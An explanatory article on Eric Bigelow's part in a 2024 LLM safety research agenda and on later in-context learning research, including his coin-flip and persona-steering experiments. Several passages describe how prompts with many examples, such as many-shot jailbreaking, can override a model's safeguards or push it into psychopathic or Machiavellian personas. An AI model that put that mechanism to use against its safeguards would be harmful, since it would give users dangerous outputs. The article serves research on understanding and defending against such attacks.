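# Eric Bigelow and the 2024 agenda "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

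## What is the agenda, and what is known about Bigelow's part in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is a research agenda that describes 18 unsolved problems that make it hard to show that these models are safe, and lists more than 200 research questions about them. It presents no new experiments. Eric Bigelow is one of its 38 original authors, listed between Usman Anwar, the first, and David Krueger, the last, both of the University of Cambridge.

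The agenda gives Bigelow's affiliation only as Harvard University. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), the only Bigelow paper the agenda cites, specifies Harvard's psychology department and its Center for Brain Science. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) adds NTT Research, an arm of the Japanese telecoms group NTT. The March 2026 version of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) lists Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading what happens inside a model, ahead of Harvard and NTT Research. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives Goodfire as the only affiliation.

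### In-context learning

Three of the four Bigelow papers named above concern in-context learning (ICL), which is also the subject of the first of the agenda's 18 problems. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt *x*, the model computes a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) for every possible next token *y*. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Ordinary training improves a model by changing the weights. Anwar and colleagues define ICL as the ability to learn a new task, or improve at a known one, from information in the prompt "without any explicit updates to the model's parameters", meaning its weights.

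A prompt might ask a model for a series of coin flips and start it with "Heads, Tails, Tails". Three flips show no clear pattern, so either word could come next. If the prompt instead starts with "Heads, Tails, Tails, Heads, Tails, Tails, Heads, Tails, Tails", most people would expect Heads. If the model also puts most of its probability on Heads, it has learned a rule (one head, then two tails) from nine words, without any change to its weights. The rule does not carry over to a new conversation. Bigelow and colleagues used prompts much like these in their 2023 experiments. In everyday use, the prompt might contain five customer complaints, each labeled with its correct category, and a sixth for the model to sort.

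ICL is a safety problem because anyone who can write a prompt can use it. Developers use it to steer a model towards good behaviour, but it also lets attackers bypass the model's safeguards. Anwar and colleagues argue that until someone understands how ICL works, nobody can predict well how a given prompt will change a deployed model's behaviour.

### Aims, definitions and structure

The agenda defines three terms in its title that people in the field use loosely. A system is *aligned* when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends (the scare quotes are the agenda's). Anwar and colleagues take that actor to be the developer, not the user. An aligned model can therefore still do the wrong thing because it lacks the ability to do the right one, and a perfectly aligned model can be dangerous if its developer wants it to be.

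A system is *safe* to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This definition covers how people deploy and use the model as well as its technical properties, but gives no criterion for what counts as a harm. It excludes intentional harm, so it is slightly narrower than the agenda, which includes malicious use as one of its 18 challenges.

*Assurance* is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. It includes behavioural tests, explanations of a model's outputs or inner workings, responsible practice by developers, and scientific understanding, which matters most for Bigelow. Engineers can vouch for a bridge or an aircraft because they know the physics. Anwar and colleagues say that without comparable knowledge of LLMs, assurance would be improbable, perhaps impossible. They regard LLMs as complex systems, in which behaviours emerge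 that nobody designed, and they doubt that testing alone will be enough. On this view, a psychologist's experiment on how a model interprets coin flips can count towards assurance, even if it doesn't involve harmful outputs.

The 18 challenges fall into three groups:

- **Scientific understanding of LLMs** has seven: in-context learning, capabilities, the effects of scale, reasoning, LLM agents, groups of interacting agents, and trade-offs between safety and performance.
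- **Development and deployment methods** has six: pretraining, finetuning, evaluation, interpretability, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the poisoning of training data.
- **Sociotechnical challenges** has five: whose values a model should encode, malicious use, trustworthiness, socioeconomic disruption, and governance.

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge "foundational" if assuring alignment and safety would be very difficult without overcoming it. They prioritized problems that are not speculative, are ready for research, and bear on the risks of current and forthcoming models. The main text is about 100 pages long, excluding references. It is written mainly for junior technical researchers who know about as much as a first-year graduate student in machine learning. Each challenge can be read on its own, and each research question is meant to be roughly big enough for a dissertation.

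The first version appeared on 15 April 2024. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* then had a revised version peer reviewed. According to Oxford's repository record, the journal accepted the article on 2 September 2024 and published it on 17 September.

### What the authorship marks support

The front page of the agenda uses two symbols to mark authors' roles, and Bigelow has neither. Fourteen people have an asterisk, for "major contribution", including Ekdeep Singh Lubana, then at the University of Michigan, and Abulhair Saparov of New York University. Another 15, including Krueger, have a double dagger, for "advisory role". The remaining nine have no symbol. One of them is Anwar, whose major role is already clear from being first author. Bigelow is among the other eight, and the front page has no explanation of what the lack of a symbol means.

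The project website of Anwar and colleagues marks Bigelow's name with a single dagger, which almost certainly means "minor contribution". This is an inference, because the page's legend lists major contribution, minor contribution and advisory role, but its surviving text has a symbol only for the first, an asterisk. The paper itself uses the double dagger for advisers, which leaves the single dagger for minor contributors. The eight people with a single dagger on the website are also exactly the eight co-authors whose names have no symbol in the paper.

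It is therefore close to a documented fact that the project classed Bigelow's part as minor. It is unclear what "minor" covers. In a document this long, it could mean drafting several paragraphs or commenting on someone else's draft. The table of contents has no entry for author contributions, and the symbols don't link anyone to a particular section.

The fullest public account of who did what is an announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. The Nonlinear Library, which turns such posts into audio, dates it to 6 June 2024. In it, Krueger and Anwar give "major credit" to Anwar, then a second-year doctoral student of Krueger's. They say Anwar came up with the project, ran it and did much of the work, from the research to the editing. They mention more than 35 authors but single out no one else.

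Krueger and Anwar state in the post that they alone wrote it and that it may not reflect the other authors' views. They criticize an "unwarranted level of optimism" about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model from its internal workings, and suggest that AI systems may not be interpretable if they do not share human concepts. They also call policymakers far too optimistic about evaluations. It would be a mistake to attribute these opinions to Bigelow, especially those on interpretability, since Bigelow went on to join a company whose business is interpretability.

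### Did Bigelow work on the in-context learning section?

No document answers this, so every answer is an inference from circumstances.

The best circumstantial evidence of Bigelow's part in the agenda is what Bigelow had published by then. The bibliography *Eric J. Bigelow*, on a site that indexes computer science authors, has 14 entries from 2016 to 2026, including the two versions of the agenda. Only four of the others predate April 2024. They are two papers for the Cognitive Science Society, on cognitive models and on how people evaluate programs, a paper on training image classifiers, and the coin-flip paper. If Bigelow was chosen for expertise on language models, that expertise was in ICL.

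The agenda cites the coin-flip paper once, in the section on ICL, where one would expect it. The paper is in a list of four works that explain ICL as task inference, the view that a prompt picks out a task the model already learned in training. On its own, the citation is weak evidence of Bigelow's involvement. Lubana, the second author of the coin-flip paper and a major contributor to the agenda, could equally have added it, and Anwar could have found the paper without help from Lubana or Bigelow. Citation counts would also point first to Saparov, who has an asterisk and whose work the same section cites twice.

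Some of the other minor contributors make the inference slightly more plausible. Tomasz Korbak has a single dagger like Bigelow, and one of the research questions on the website is how to extend a pretraining method from a 2023 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The governance section cites a paper by Lewis Hammond, another of the eight, on the risks of agents that interact with one another. But the citations could look the same whether Anwar asked specialists to help with the parts nearest their own research or the agenda simply cited people who publish on those topics.

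A change between the April and September versions gives a clearer case. The section on ICL has five subsections in April, and the September text adds a new one, in third place, on what a prompt can specify in context. It discusses a 2024 result by Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues. Petrov is also one of four authors added in September, along with Schroeder de Witt, Motwani and Torr. This suggests that Petrov wrote the new subsection or helped with it. (A referee could have asked for the addition and Petrov could have joined to check it, but his role would be much the same.) If so, the project took on an author at least once, in this same section, to cover his own research. One case in a revision is weak evidence of how Anwar divided up the work months earlier, but it does make a similar role for Bigelow easier to believe.

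Personal ties may explain how Bigelow came to be on the author list. He had already published with Krueger, the agenda's senior author, and Lubana, one of its major contributors, on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023), the five-author paper on image classifiers. An invitation through either of them seems likely, but it could have been to work on anything, and the joint paper has nothing to do with ICL.

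Bigelow may also have commented on another section, the agenda's second challenge, which is on capabilities. It starts from the idea that the abilities of LLMs may have a different "shape" from human ones, so that concepts made for measuring people fit them badly. A researcher in a psychology department could have commented usefully on that. But the only evidence linking him to this section is that the subject suits him, while the ICL section has both a suitable subject and a citation. ICL is therefore the better guess, though he may have commented on both sections or on neither.

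No public statement by Bigelow about the agenda is known, nor is a homepage, CV or thesis; the bibliography's category for doctoral theses is empty. Two later papers by Bigelow and colleagues cite the agenda in passing. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues cite it in 2024 as one of several examples of research on understanding how LLMs behave. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues cite it in their first paragraph to support the point that a model's outputs need to have desirable properties, such as not being violent or sycophantic. Neither paper mentions Bigelow's own part in the agenda. The second paper is entirely about ICL, but its review of theories of ICL cites the coin-flip paper and not the agenda.

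## What does the agenda say is not understood about in-context learning?

The agenda's section on ICL calls it "black-box" because people can see that a prompt changes a model's behaviour, but not how. So even if a model does well on the prompts a developer has tested, the developer can't firmly predict how it will respond to the prompts users write. Besides the risk to safeguards, Anwar and colleagues warn that context might give a model a dangerous ability that it lacked during the developer's tests. Newer models also accept much longer prompts, which makes ICL more powerful and creates further risks.

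### Two theories and one prompt

Suppose a user prompts a model with the number pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and asks which number goes with 5. The pairs fit the rule *y* = 2*x*, so the natural answer is 10. Anwar and colleagues describe two competing theories of how the model gets from the pairs to an answer.

On the task-inference view, the model reads the pairs, finds the task stored in its weights that fits them best, and applies that task to 5. The agenda cites the coin-flip paper, among others, for this view. In a related version, the model learns template circuits during training, then retrieves them and fills them with the words of the prompt.

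Mesa-optimization is a more surprising idea. Training is an optimizer that adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. On this view, the weights come to encode a second optimizer, which has its own objective and runs on each prompt. It might start with a slope of 0, measure its error on the three pairs, change the slope to reduce the error, and repeat. With a suitable step size, this procedure (gradient descent) takes the slope from 0 to 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.95, approaching 2. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the slope exists only in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

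A transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, can implement such a procedure. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bai and colleagues that a transformer with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent on a small neural network. Bai and colleagues also showed that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms based on the prompt.

The theories' predictions differ most clearly when the task is new. Suppose the training data contained only the slopes 1 and 4. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives formulas for the best possible predictor of each kind. The *memorizing* predictor averages the slopes from training, weighting each by exp(−*E*/2ε²), where *E* is the slope's total squared error on the examples and ε² is the variance of the noise in the data. If ε² is 1, then *E* is 14 for slope 1 and 56 for slope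 4. Slope 1 gets over a billion times more weight, so the answer is 5. The *generalizing* predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line but pulls its slope slightly towards zero. Its slope is 28/15, or about 1.87, so its answer is 9.3. More examples of the same rule would bring that answer closer to 10, while the memorizing predictor's answer would stay at 5.

An answer near 10 would rule out a model that only picks from a stored list of slopes, but it would not prove mesa-optimization. The model might have learned the broader task "multiply by some number" in training and be inferring the number from the prompt, which is still task inference. Mesa-optimization is a claim about the computation inside the model, so outputs alone can't show whether it is happening. Most of the experiments below compare memorizing with generalizing, so they test the agenda's distinction only indirectly.

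### The agenda's objections to each theory

Anwar and colleagues consider task inference a partial explanation of in-context learning. The works they cite on it cover only learning from worked examples, or demonstrations, but models can also learn in context from interactive feedback. These works do not explain how a model learns several tasks from one prompt, together or in sequence. Some assume that a process much simpler than real language generated the training text.

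New tasks are a further problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that if a task had zero probability in pretraining, a model that infers tasks cannot select it directly, whatever the examples show. The paper's solution is that an agent can carry out a new task in parts. This helps with long tasks that break up into familiar steps, but it is less clear that it helps with a single new rule, such as the slope of 2 above.

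The objection to mesa-optimization is that most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments on toy problems, mainly simple supervised tasks. These experiments show that transformers *can* run learning algorithms, but when the agenda appeared, it was still unclear whether training on ordinary text produces such an algorithm. Even for linear regression, researchers disagreed about whether transformers run gradient descent or a faster procedure, the iterative Newton method. Anwar and colleagues ask for better ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning.

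### Limits, circuits, data and design

The agenda's other four subsections on ICL are less about choosing between the theories. The one added in the September 2024 version covers what a prompt can make a model do when its weights are fixed. A model is a *universal approximator in context* if some prompt can make it imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Earlier work had shown that this is possible if the weights already encode every function, which would take an unrealistically large model. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a relatively small model can do it without memorizing the functions. If deployed models had this property, no amount of safety training could fully prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But the proof uses weights set by hand and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knew whether ordinary training produces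 models with this property.

The agenda also discusses circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Interpretability methods cannot yet explain ICL in general, so Anwar and colleagues recommend case studies with restricted tasks and prompts. In one such study, a small number of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried a compact representation of the task. In another, which gave the model examples with wrong labels, heads in the late layers copied the false information.

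The agenda lists properties of pretraining data that may produce ICL, such as task diversity, "burstiness" (items that come in clusters) and compositional structure. The evidence came mainly from simple settings, and it was unclear which of these properties matters in real text. A property may also help in one way and hurt in another. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives one such trade-off, in which "heavier tails" (more frequent extreme or unusual cases) help a model select the right task but hurt generalization when training data is limited.

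Design choices also affect ICL. Larger models learn stronger associations during training, but prompts also override those associations more easily. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, makes this overriding less likely. Very long training may cause ICL to fade as the model comes to rely on what is in its weights. Anwar and colleagues hope that developers could use these effects to strengthen or weaken ICL.

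### The eight research questions

The section ends with eight questions, here in shortened form:

1. Can either theory be extended to explain everything that ICL does in LLMs?
2. How does ICL resemble other kinds of learning, and how does it differ, given that it also works with feedback, explanations and patterns of reasoning?
3. Which learning algorithms can transformers run in context?
4. Which simplified settings reflect real language better than linear regression does but are still tractable?
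5. How far are different architectures universal approximators in context, which functions can real models learn this way, and how do training data and objectives affect this?
6. Can interpretability give a *general* account of ICL, including why it varies with the task, the prompt style and the architecture?
7. Which properties of large text datasets produce ICL?
8. How do the parts of pretraining and finetuning affect ICL, and can developers use this to control its strength?

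### Later evidence from small models

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of when models memorize and when they generalize. The team trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression, classification and predicting draws of balls from urns. They varied the number of training tasks and the length of training, then compared each model's predictions with those of the memorizing and generalizing predictors.

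Models that saw few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and models that saw many behaved like the generalizing one. In between, models generalized at first and then drifted into memorizing as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss (prediction error on the training data) and complexity. They treat a model's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, and the log-odds in favour of memorizing as

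η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*.

Here *N* is the amount of training. Compared with the generalizing predictor, the memorizing predictor has a loss lower by Δ*L* and a complexity higher by *C*. Early in training, *N* is small, so the difference in complexity matters more and the model behaves more like the generalizing predictor. Later, the difference in loss matters more, and the model switches to behaving more like the memorizing predictor. More tasks mean more to store, which raises *C* and delays the switch.

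The formula has only three fitted constants: α, γ and one inside *C*. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions across many variations of the set-up, and it did about as well in the other settings. But the settings suit an account with only two strategies, and the analysis covers only the kinds of sequence that the models saw in training. The measure of complexity is also rough, because Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it from how far they could compress the code and data for each predictor.

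Turnbull and Simon offer a rival explanation for the same regression task. They studied kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, and which do not learn new internal features. Their theory matched measured errors for up to 50,000 training prompts. It describes a kernel machine that first learns the average training task, then something close to the generalizing solution and, with enough data, the individual tasks. On this account, generalizing is a stage on the way to memorizing, not a separate strategy that competes with it. A system with no learned circuits can therefore succeed on new tasks, so such success is weak evidence for mesa-optimization.

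The two accounts recommend measuring different things. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the number of tasks as central because it determines how much the model must store. Turnbull and Simon argue that the shape of the task distribution matters more. In their experiments with transformers, making the distribution closer to a bell curve while keeping the number of tasks fixed substantially delayed memorization.

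Other small transformers do develop separate circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. The models generalized by looking up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. They memorized with a different circuit, which summarized the whole sequence and used the summary to identify a chain from training. The models memorized when the number of training chains was below one threshold, and appeared to keep generalizing indefinitely when it was above a second, higher threshold. Between the two, they generalized for a while and then memorized. Gibson and colleagues also found that a minimal version of the memorizing circuit can generalize under some conditions, so the same behaviour can come from different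 mechanisms.

### Later evidence from language models

Results from models trained on natural language are more mixed. A few months after the agenda, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 regression problems such as estimating a used car's price from its fuel economy and mileage. Replacing the example prices with random numbers made the estimates worse, especially with 100 examples, so the models were using the prices in the examples. Hiding the feature names also made the estimates worse, so the models were using stored knowledge too. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested models on randomly sampled mathematical functions, which removed most of the help from stored knowledge. With up to 49 examples, Qwen-3 models made much smaller errors than a rule that copies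 the nearest example's answer, and their errors were generally close to those of a strong statistical method set up for the kind of function being sampled. Simple retrieval can't easily explain these results, but they don't show which algorithm the models run.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads in Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They found that some heads recognize which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and others select the label that fits the text. This suggests that LLMs combine recognition and learning. But "learning" here means matching texts to labels, which need not involve an internal optimizer.

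The ability is also less general than a textbook algorithm. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested models on random token sequences that are very unlikely to appear in any training text. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters completed a repeated ten-token pattern correctly at least 98.6% of the time, which simple memorization can't explain. However, accuracy fell when the tokens were rarer. When the task was to repeat the token at a given position in a list of four, the largest Pythia model was right 90.1% of the time for the last position but only 22.4% for the second.

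A language model can switch back and forth between strategies during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on prompts with a misleading pattern. In one test, the example sums had the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models generalized more often but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

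These reversals do not fit easily with the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which more training on a fixed set of tasks can only push a model towards memorizing. The comparison is loose, because continuing a number sequence differs from recalling a training task. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which dominates. In a small trial, they steered the model towards either behaviour by selecting the data. The swings may also matter for safety. After the same further training, a version from a good phase scored 53% on a test of resistance to one kind of attack on its safeguards, while a version from a bad phase scored 21%.

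## What have Bigelow's experiments shown about how models learn in context?

Two of Bigelow's papers study how a model's behaviour changes as its prompt gets longer. The coin-flip paper, which the agenda cites, found that GPT models could switch abruptly from random-looking output to repeating a pattern. *Belief Dynamics*, first posted two years later, gives an equation for when these switches happen. Both papers describe a model as if it held beliefs about what is generating the text and revised them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

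### The coin-flip experiments

The coin-flip paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and has a workshop version, *Subjective Randomness and In-Context Learning*. Bigelow and colleagues chose coin flips partly because a flip has only two outcomes, which let them calculate the probability a model gave to every possible continuation of a short sequence. Psychologists had also studied how people judge such sequences. A fair coin is equally likely to produce TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT (1 in 256 each), but most people think TTHTHHTH looks more random.

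One explanation is that a sequence looks non-random if a short program could produce it. A fair coin produces any given sequence *x* of *n* flips with probability 2^(−*n*). The non-random alternative gets probability 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*. The score for randomness is then

log₂ *P*(*x* | random) − log₂ *P*(*x* | non-random) = *K* − *n*.

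Repeating a pattern adds very little to *K*, so each further flip lowers the score by about one bit.

The main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that was no longer available by January 2024. The team also tested other versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several older OpenAI models, and found some of the same results in large open models such as Llama 2. In some prompts, the team asked the model for 1,000 flips of a coin with a given chance of tails. In others, they showed it a sequence and asked whether it came from a random process.

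When the prompt contained only one flip, text-davinci-003 wrote random-looking sequences that showed the gambler's fallacy, a common human bias. It avoided long runs of heads or tails, and its sequences stayed closer to the requested average than real flips would. A simple formula that looks at only the last five flips and pulls the next one back towards the average reproduced part of this behaviour.

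The switch appeared when the prompt repeated a pattern such as "Heads, Tails, Tails". Three of the 64 possible six-flip continuations follow the pattern (one for each point in the cycle where a continuation could start), so random flips would follow it about 5% of the time. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the total probability of these three continuations started low, then rose sharply to nearly 100% as the prompt grew. The change was smoother in text-davinci-003. But when asked to judge sequences built from nine different patterns, text-davinci-003 was highly confident that short ones were random, and as the sequences grew, it quickly became just as confident that they were not.

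Length alone did not cause this reversal. When the flips really were random, the model's average probability for "random" was higher for short sequences, but it levelled off at about 60% instead of falling to nearly zero. The model also did not simply forget its instructions and copy the recent text. When Bigelow and colleagues added long runs of alternating heads and tails to ten exam questions, text-davinci-003 still gave a high probability to returning to the question after hundreds of tokens in most cases. It is harder to explain why the smallest model, text-ada-001, also had S-shaped curves, which turned at about 50 flips whatever the pattern was. An S-shaped curve alone therefore does not show that a model has recognized a pattern.

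### Selecting or averaging hypotheses

Bigelow and colleagues took the sharp switches as evidence that a model selects a single hypothesis at a time. The alternative is *model averaging*, in which every hypothesis *h* contributes to the prediction in proportion to its probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *h*) *p*(*h* | *x*).

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the next flip. In the paper's toy example, a model initially assigns a 75% probability to the flips being random and 25% to their alternating. If it uses only the more likely hypothesis, the probability it gives to the next flip fitting the alternating pattern is 50% after one matching flip and 100% after two. If it averages over both hypotheses, that probability is 70% after one matching flip, 79% after two and 86% after three.

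But the gradual rise depends on the starting beliefs. If the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of randomness, averaging gives a 52% probability that the next flip will match after five matching flips, and over 98% after 15. This is also a plateau followed by a quick switch, so the sharp switches don't establish selection. They are better evidence against accounts in which error falls steadily with each example, which is how Bigelow and colleagues describe theories of ICL as linear regression.

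The paper calls its general approach *cognitive interpretability*, which means inferring from a model's outputs, without looking at its activations, which latent concepts (hidden hypotheses about what is generating the text) are guiding it. The approach falls between benchmarks, which usually record only whether answers are right, and mechanistic interpretability, which traces the circuits that produce them. Cognitive science falls between behaviourism and neurobiology in much the same way.

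Bigelow and colleagues drew partly on research on children. Between the ages of about three and a half and five, children go from knowing a few number words to understanding how counting works. Psychologists have modelled this as one hypothesis overtaking another. An average over many children would hide the jump each child makes, and Bigelow and colleagues warn that averages over many prompts may hide similar jumps in LLMs. If so, a model that behaves well through most of a conversation could start behaving differently after one more example.

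### An equation for prompts and steering

In the 2025 paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Bigelow and colleagues studied personas instead of coin flips. They also used a second way to change a model's behaviour, *activation steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. To make the vector, they recorded activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as answers that fit a persona and answers that don't, and subtracted the second set's average from the first's. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the persona, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

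The five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a statement such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants. The prompt contained up to 128 questions already answered in line with the persona, followed by a new one. The team measured the model's probability of giving the answer that fitted the persona.

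Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

log [*p*(*c* | *x*) / *p*(*c*′ | *x*)] = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *c* is the persona, *c*′ is any other behaviour, and *x* is the prompt.
- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- *m* is the amount of steering, which is negative when it pushes away from the persona.
- *a* is the effect of one unit of steering.
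- *b* is the prior log-odds, the model's leaning before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona that the model normally avoids.
- γ sets the strength of the evidence from the examples.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose force.

If the log-odds are *L*, the probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)).

Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. If every example counted equally, that term would be γ*N*. Earlier studies had found that LLMs gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues replaced *N* with *N*^(1−α), following the derivation that Wurgaft and colleagues had used for training data. For steering, they assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that moving along it raises the log-odds at a constant rate.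 Steering therefore adds *am* to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains.

This is why the paper describes steering as a change to the prior. The label is partly a convention, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect on the outputs. Experiments can test the claim that the effects of steering and of the examples add, so that steering doesn't change how much the examples count.

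The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

*N** = [−(*am* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 2, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Then *N** = (6 − 2*m*)². Without steering (*m* = 0), the model needs 36 examples to reach the tipping point. Half a unit of steering towards the persona (*m* = 0.5) reduces this to 25.

| Steering (*m*) | Examples needed (*N**) | Probability of a persona answer after 30 examples |
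|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49 | 18% |
| 0 | 36 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 62% |
| 1 | 16 | 81% |

A prompt with 30 examples is therefore below the tipping point without steering, but above it with half a unit of steering. The equation also implies that enough examples will outweigh any fixed prior or any fixed amount of steering away from the persona, because the evidence term grows without limit. This fits many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

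### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and dataset. Each fit used 725 data points, from 29 amounts of steering and 25 prompt lengths, and each point was an average over 100 random sequences of examples. They then left out a few neighbouring amounts of steering at a time and predicted the results for them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. It was about as high for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona. The correlation between predicted and actual tipping points was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the three smaller models.

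The equation also worked beyond these personas. The correlation was 0.96 when Llama had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, and 0.87 for traits it already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

These are strong results, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the left-out amounts of steering lay between amounts the team had used for fitting, and every fit included all the prompt lengths. A developer worried about jailbreaks would need to predict the effect of long prompts from short ones, which is harder. Many of the measured probabilities were also close to 100%, because the models often adopted a persona after relatively few examples. Any S-shaped curve that rose in the right place would match those points.

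The equation also failed under very strong steering, which drove answers towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Where it worked, it usually worked in only one layer or a few. The experiments covered only one way of making steering vectors and treated each concept as either present or absent.

### Do LLMs follow Bayes' rule?

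A good fit to a Bayesian equation does not show that a model updates correctly in general. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested updating more directly on small open models. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Telling models without instruction tuning how biased the coin was had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing the models flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but some error remained even after 100.

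Gupta and colleagues then gave the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models gave more weight to recent flips, whereas Bayes' rule weights all flips equally if the coin's bias is fixed. To measure this, the team fitted a discount factor, which multiplies a flip's weight each time another flip follows it. It ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where 1 would mean no forgetting. Gupta and colleagues concluded that LLMs broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

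That conclusion is too favorable to some of the models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Bigelow's 2025 paper, had a discount factor of 0.47, so a flip had only 2% of its original weight after five more flips. A Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also discount older flips somewhat. But if Llama discounted examples this quickly on every task, adding more than a handful would have almost no effect, whereas in Bigelow's equation the evidence keeps growing. The persona experiments can't show whether it does, because all the examples in a prompt pointed the same way. Prompts that mixed examples for and against a persona, in different orders, would be a better test.

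Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a paper on Apple's research site. They asked whether models' updates were consistent with the models' own stated beliefs. They obtained a model's prior over four hypotheses and its estimates of how likely the evidence was under each one, combined these by Bayes' rule, and measured how far the model's actual update was from the result. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb.

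The rules of thumb often did better on the tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' estimates of likelihood are wrong. Suppose a model starts with even odds on a diagnosis and treats a symptom as ten times more likely if the diagnosis is right, when it is actually twice as likely. Under Bayes' rule, the model would then give the diagnosis a probability of 91%, but the correct answer is 67%. A cautious rule that stopped at 70% would be inconsistent with the model's own estimates but much closer to the correct answer. So a model can update by Bayes' rule and still be badly wrong, which matters if developers take a Bayesian fit as a sign of reliability.

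Another criticism concerns the *martingale property*. If a model gives heads a 60% chance and would move to 70% after seeing heads, it should move to 45% after tails, so that its expected prediction stays at 60%. A Bayesian's predictions have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which modern LLMs violated it, even on simple synthetic data.

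The 2025 paper does not discuss Gupta and colleagues' results, and its latest version came out two months before the Apple paper. It does remark that its equation fits averages of a model's behaviour better than the raw data, which is the closest it comes to a reply. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to people, whose individual judgments can be poor even when their average is nearly optimal. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), by Leon Chlon and colleagues, supports a similar view, that models are Bayesian on average across orderings of the prompt but not for each ordering. The reply is reasonable as a description of LLMs but weaker as a basis for safety, because a user sends one prompt in one order and, as the coin-flip paper warned, averages can hide sudden changes.

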